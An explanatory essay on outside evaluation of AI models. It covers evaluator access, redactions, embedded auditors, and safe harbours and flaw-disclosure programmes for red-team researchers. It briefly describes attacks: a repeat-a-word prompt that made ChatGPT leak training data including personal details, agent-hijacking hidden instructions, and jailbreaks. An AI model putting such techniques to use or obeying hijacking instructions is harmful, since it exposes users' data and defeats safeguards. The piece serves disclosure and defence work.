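The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), shows that a report without redactions can rest on much less evidence than one with many. A reader should therefore check what evidence the evaluator saw before counting the company's redactions.

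### Secure access and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit what they share outside the company, since stolen weights or a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. Attackers also target evaluators. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

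Working on the developer's premises removes much of this risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in the company's offices on its equipment. To protect the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise records that nobody outside may read. An auditor can also write a test and have it run where the weights are stored, so that only the results leave, but somebody still has to confirm that the test ran on the right model.

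OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This prevents careless remarks from being reported as findings, but it could also keep an investigation's most revealing evidence from being published. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

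Trade secrets are a harder problem than theft, because working in a secure room helps prevent theft but doesn't determine what the auditor may publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible and deserves some weight from anyone worried about the pace of AI development. But the public can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or hides an embarrassing forecast.

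Letting someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator see the evidence would help. A second team with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed. Officials could read the full report in confidence, though the Illinois audit law gives them no clear right to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

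### Reporting a flaw from outside

Most people who find faults in AI models, such as academics, journalists and customers, have no contract with the developer to test them. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or extract data, so a researcher who checks whether a safeguard works may be breaking those terms. The company can close the researcher's account, and in some cases might sue.

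*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. The technical protection matters more in everyday practice because a researcher cannot continue without an account. One of the paper's contributors, the artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes from films.

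Companies can object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and giving suspended users a proper appeal. The protection would also depend on conduct, so it would not cover someone who published stolen personal data. These measures answer most of the objection, but vetting may exclude the amateurs who find many of the strangest faults.

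Longpre and a large group of colleagues followed with a second paper in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security holes, and a centre to pass each report to every company affected. The centre is the main addition to ordinary software practice. A trick that defeats one chatbot often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

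In an earlier case of coordinated disclosure, researchers found in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. ChatGPT then began warning some users who made such requests that they might be breaking its terms. The warning may have discouraged attackers, but it would also have discouraged anyone checking whether the fault was gone.

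Several developers now offer part of what Longpre and colleagues asked for:

- OpenAI has promised legal protection for security research within the rules of its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, since 2023. It launched a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026, covering such things as hidden instructions that hijack an agent, but not ordinary jailbreaks.
- Anthropic's disclosure policy protects good-faith security research. Since 2024 it has also paid researchers, at first by invitation, for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of dangerous question.
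- Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays for attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak data, and sends complaints about a model's answers to the product's feedback form.

On their original terms, none of these gives general protection to a researcher who studies bias, false medical advice or dangerous answers. Governments have not provided that protection either. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In its triennial review in October 2024, the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research on AI bias and similar faults from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

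Before testing, a researcher should read the current terms and ask the company in writing about anything unclear. A useful report gives the model's name, the date, the exact inputs and settings, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because ten dangerous answers in ten attempts call for a different repair than ten in a million, and screenshots of the ten answers would not show the difference.
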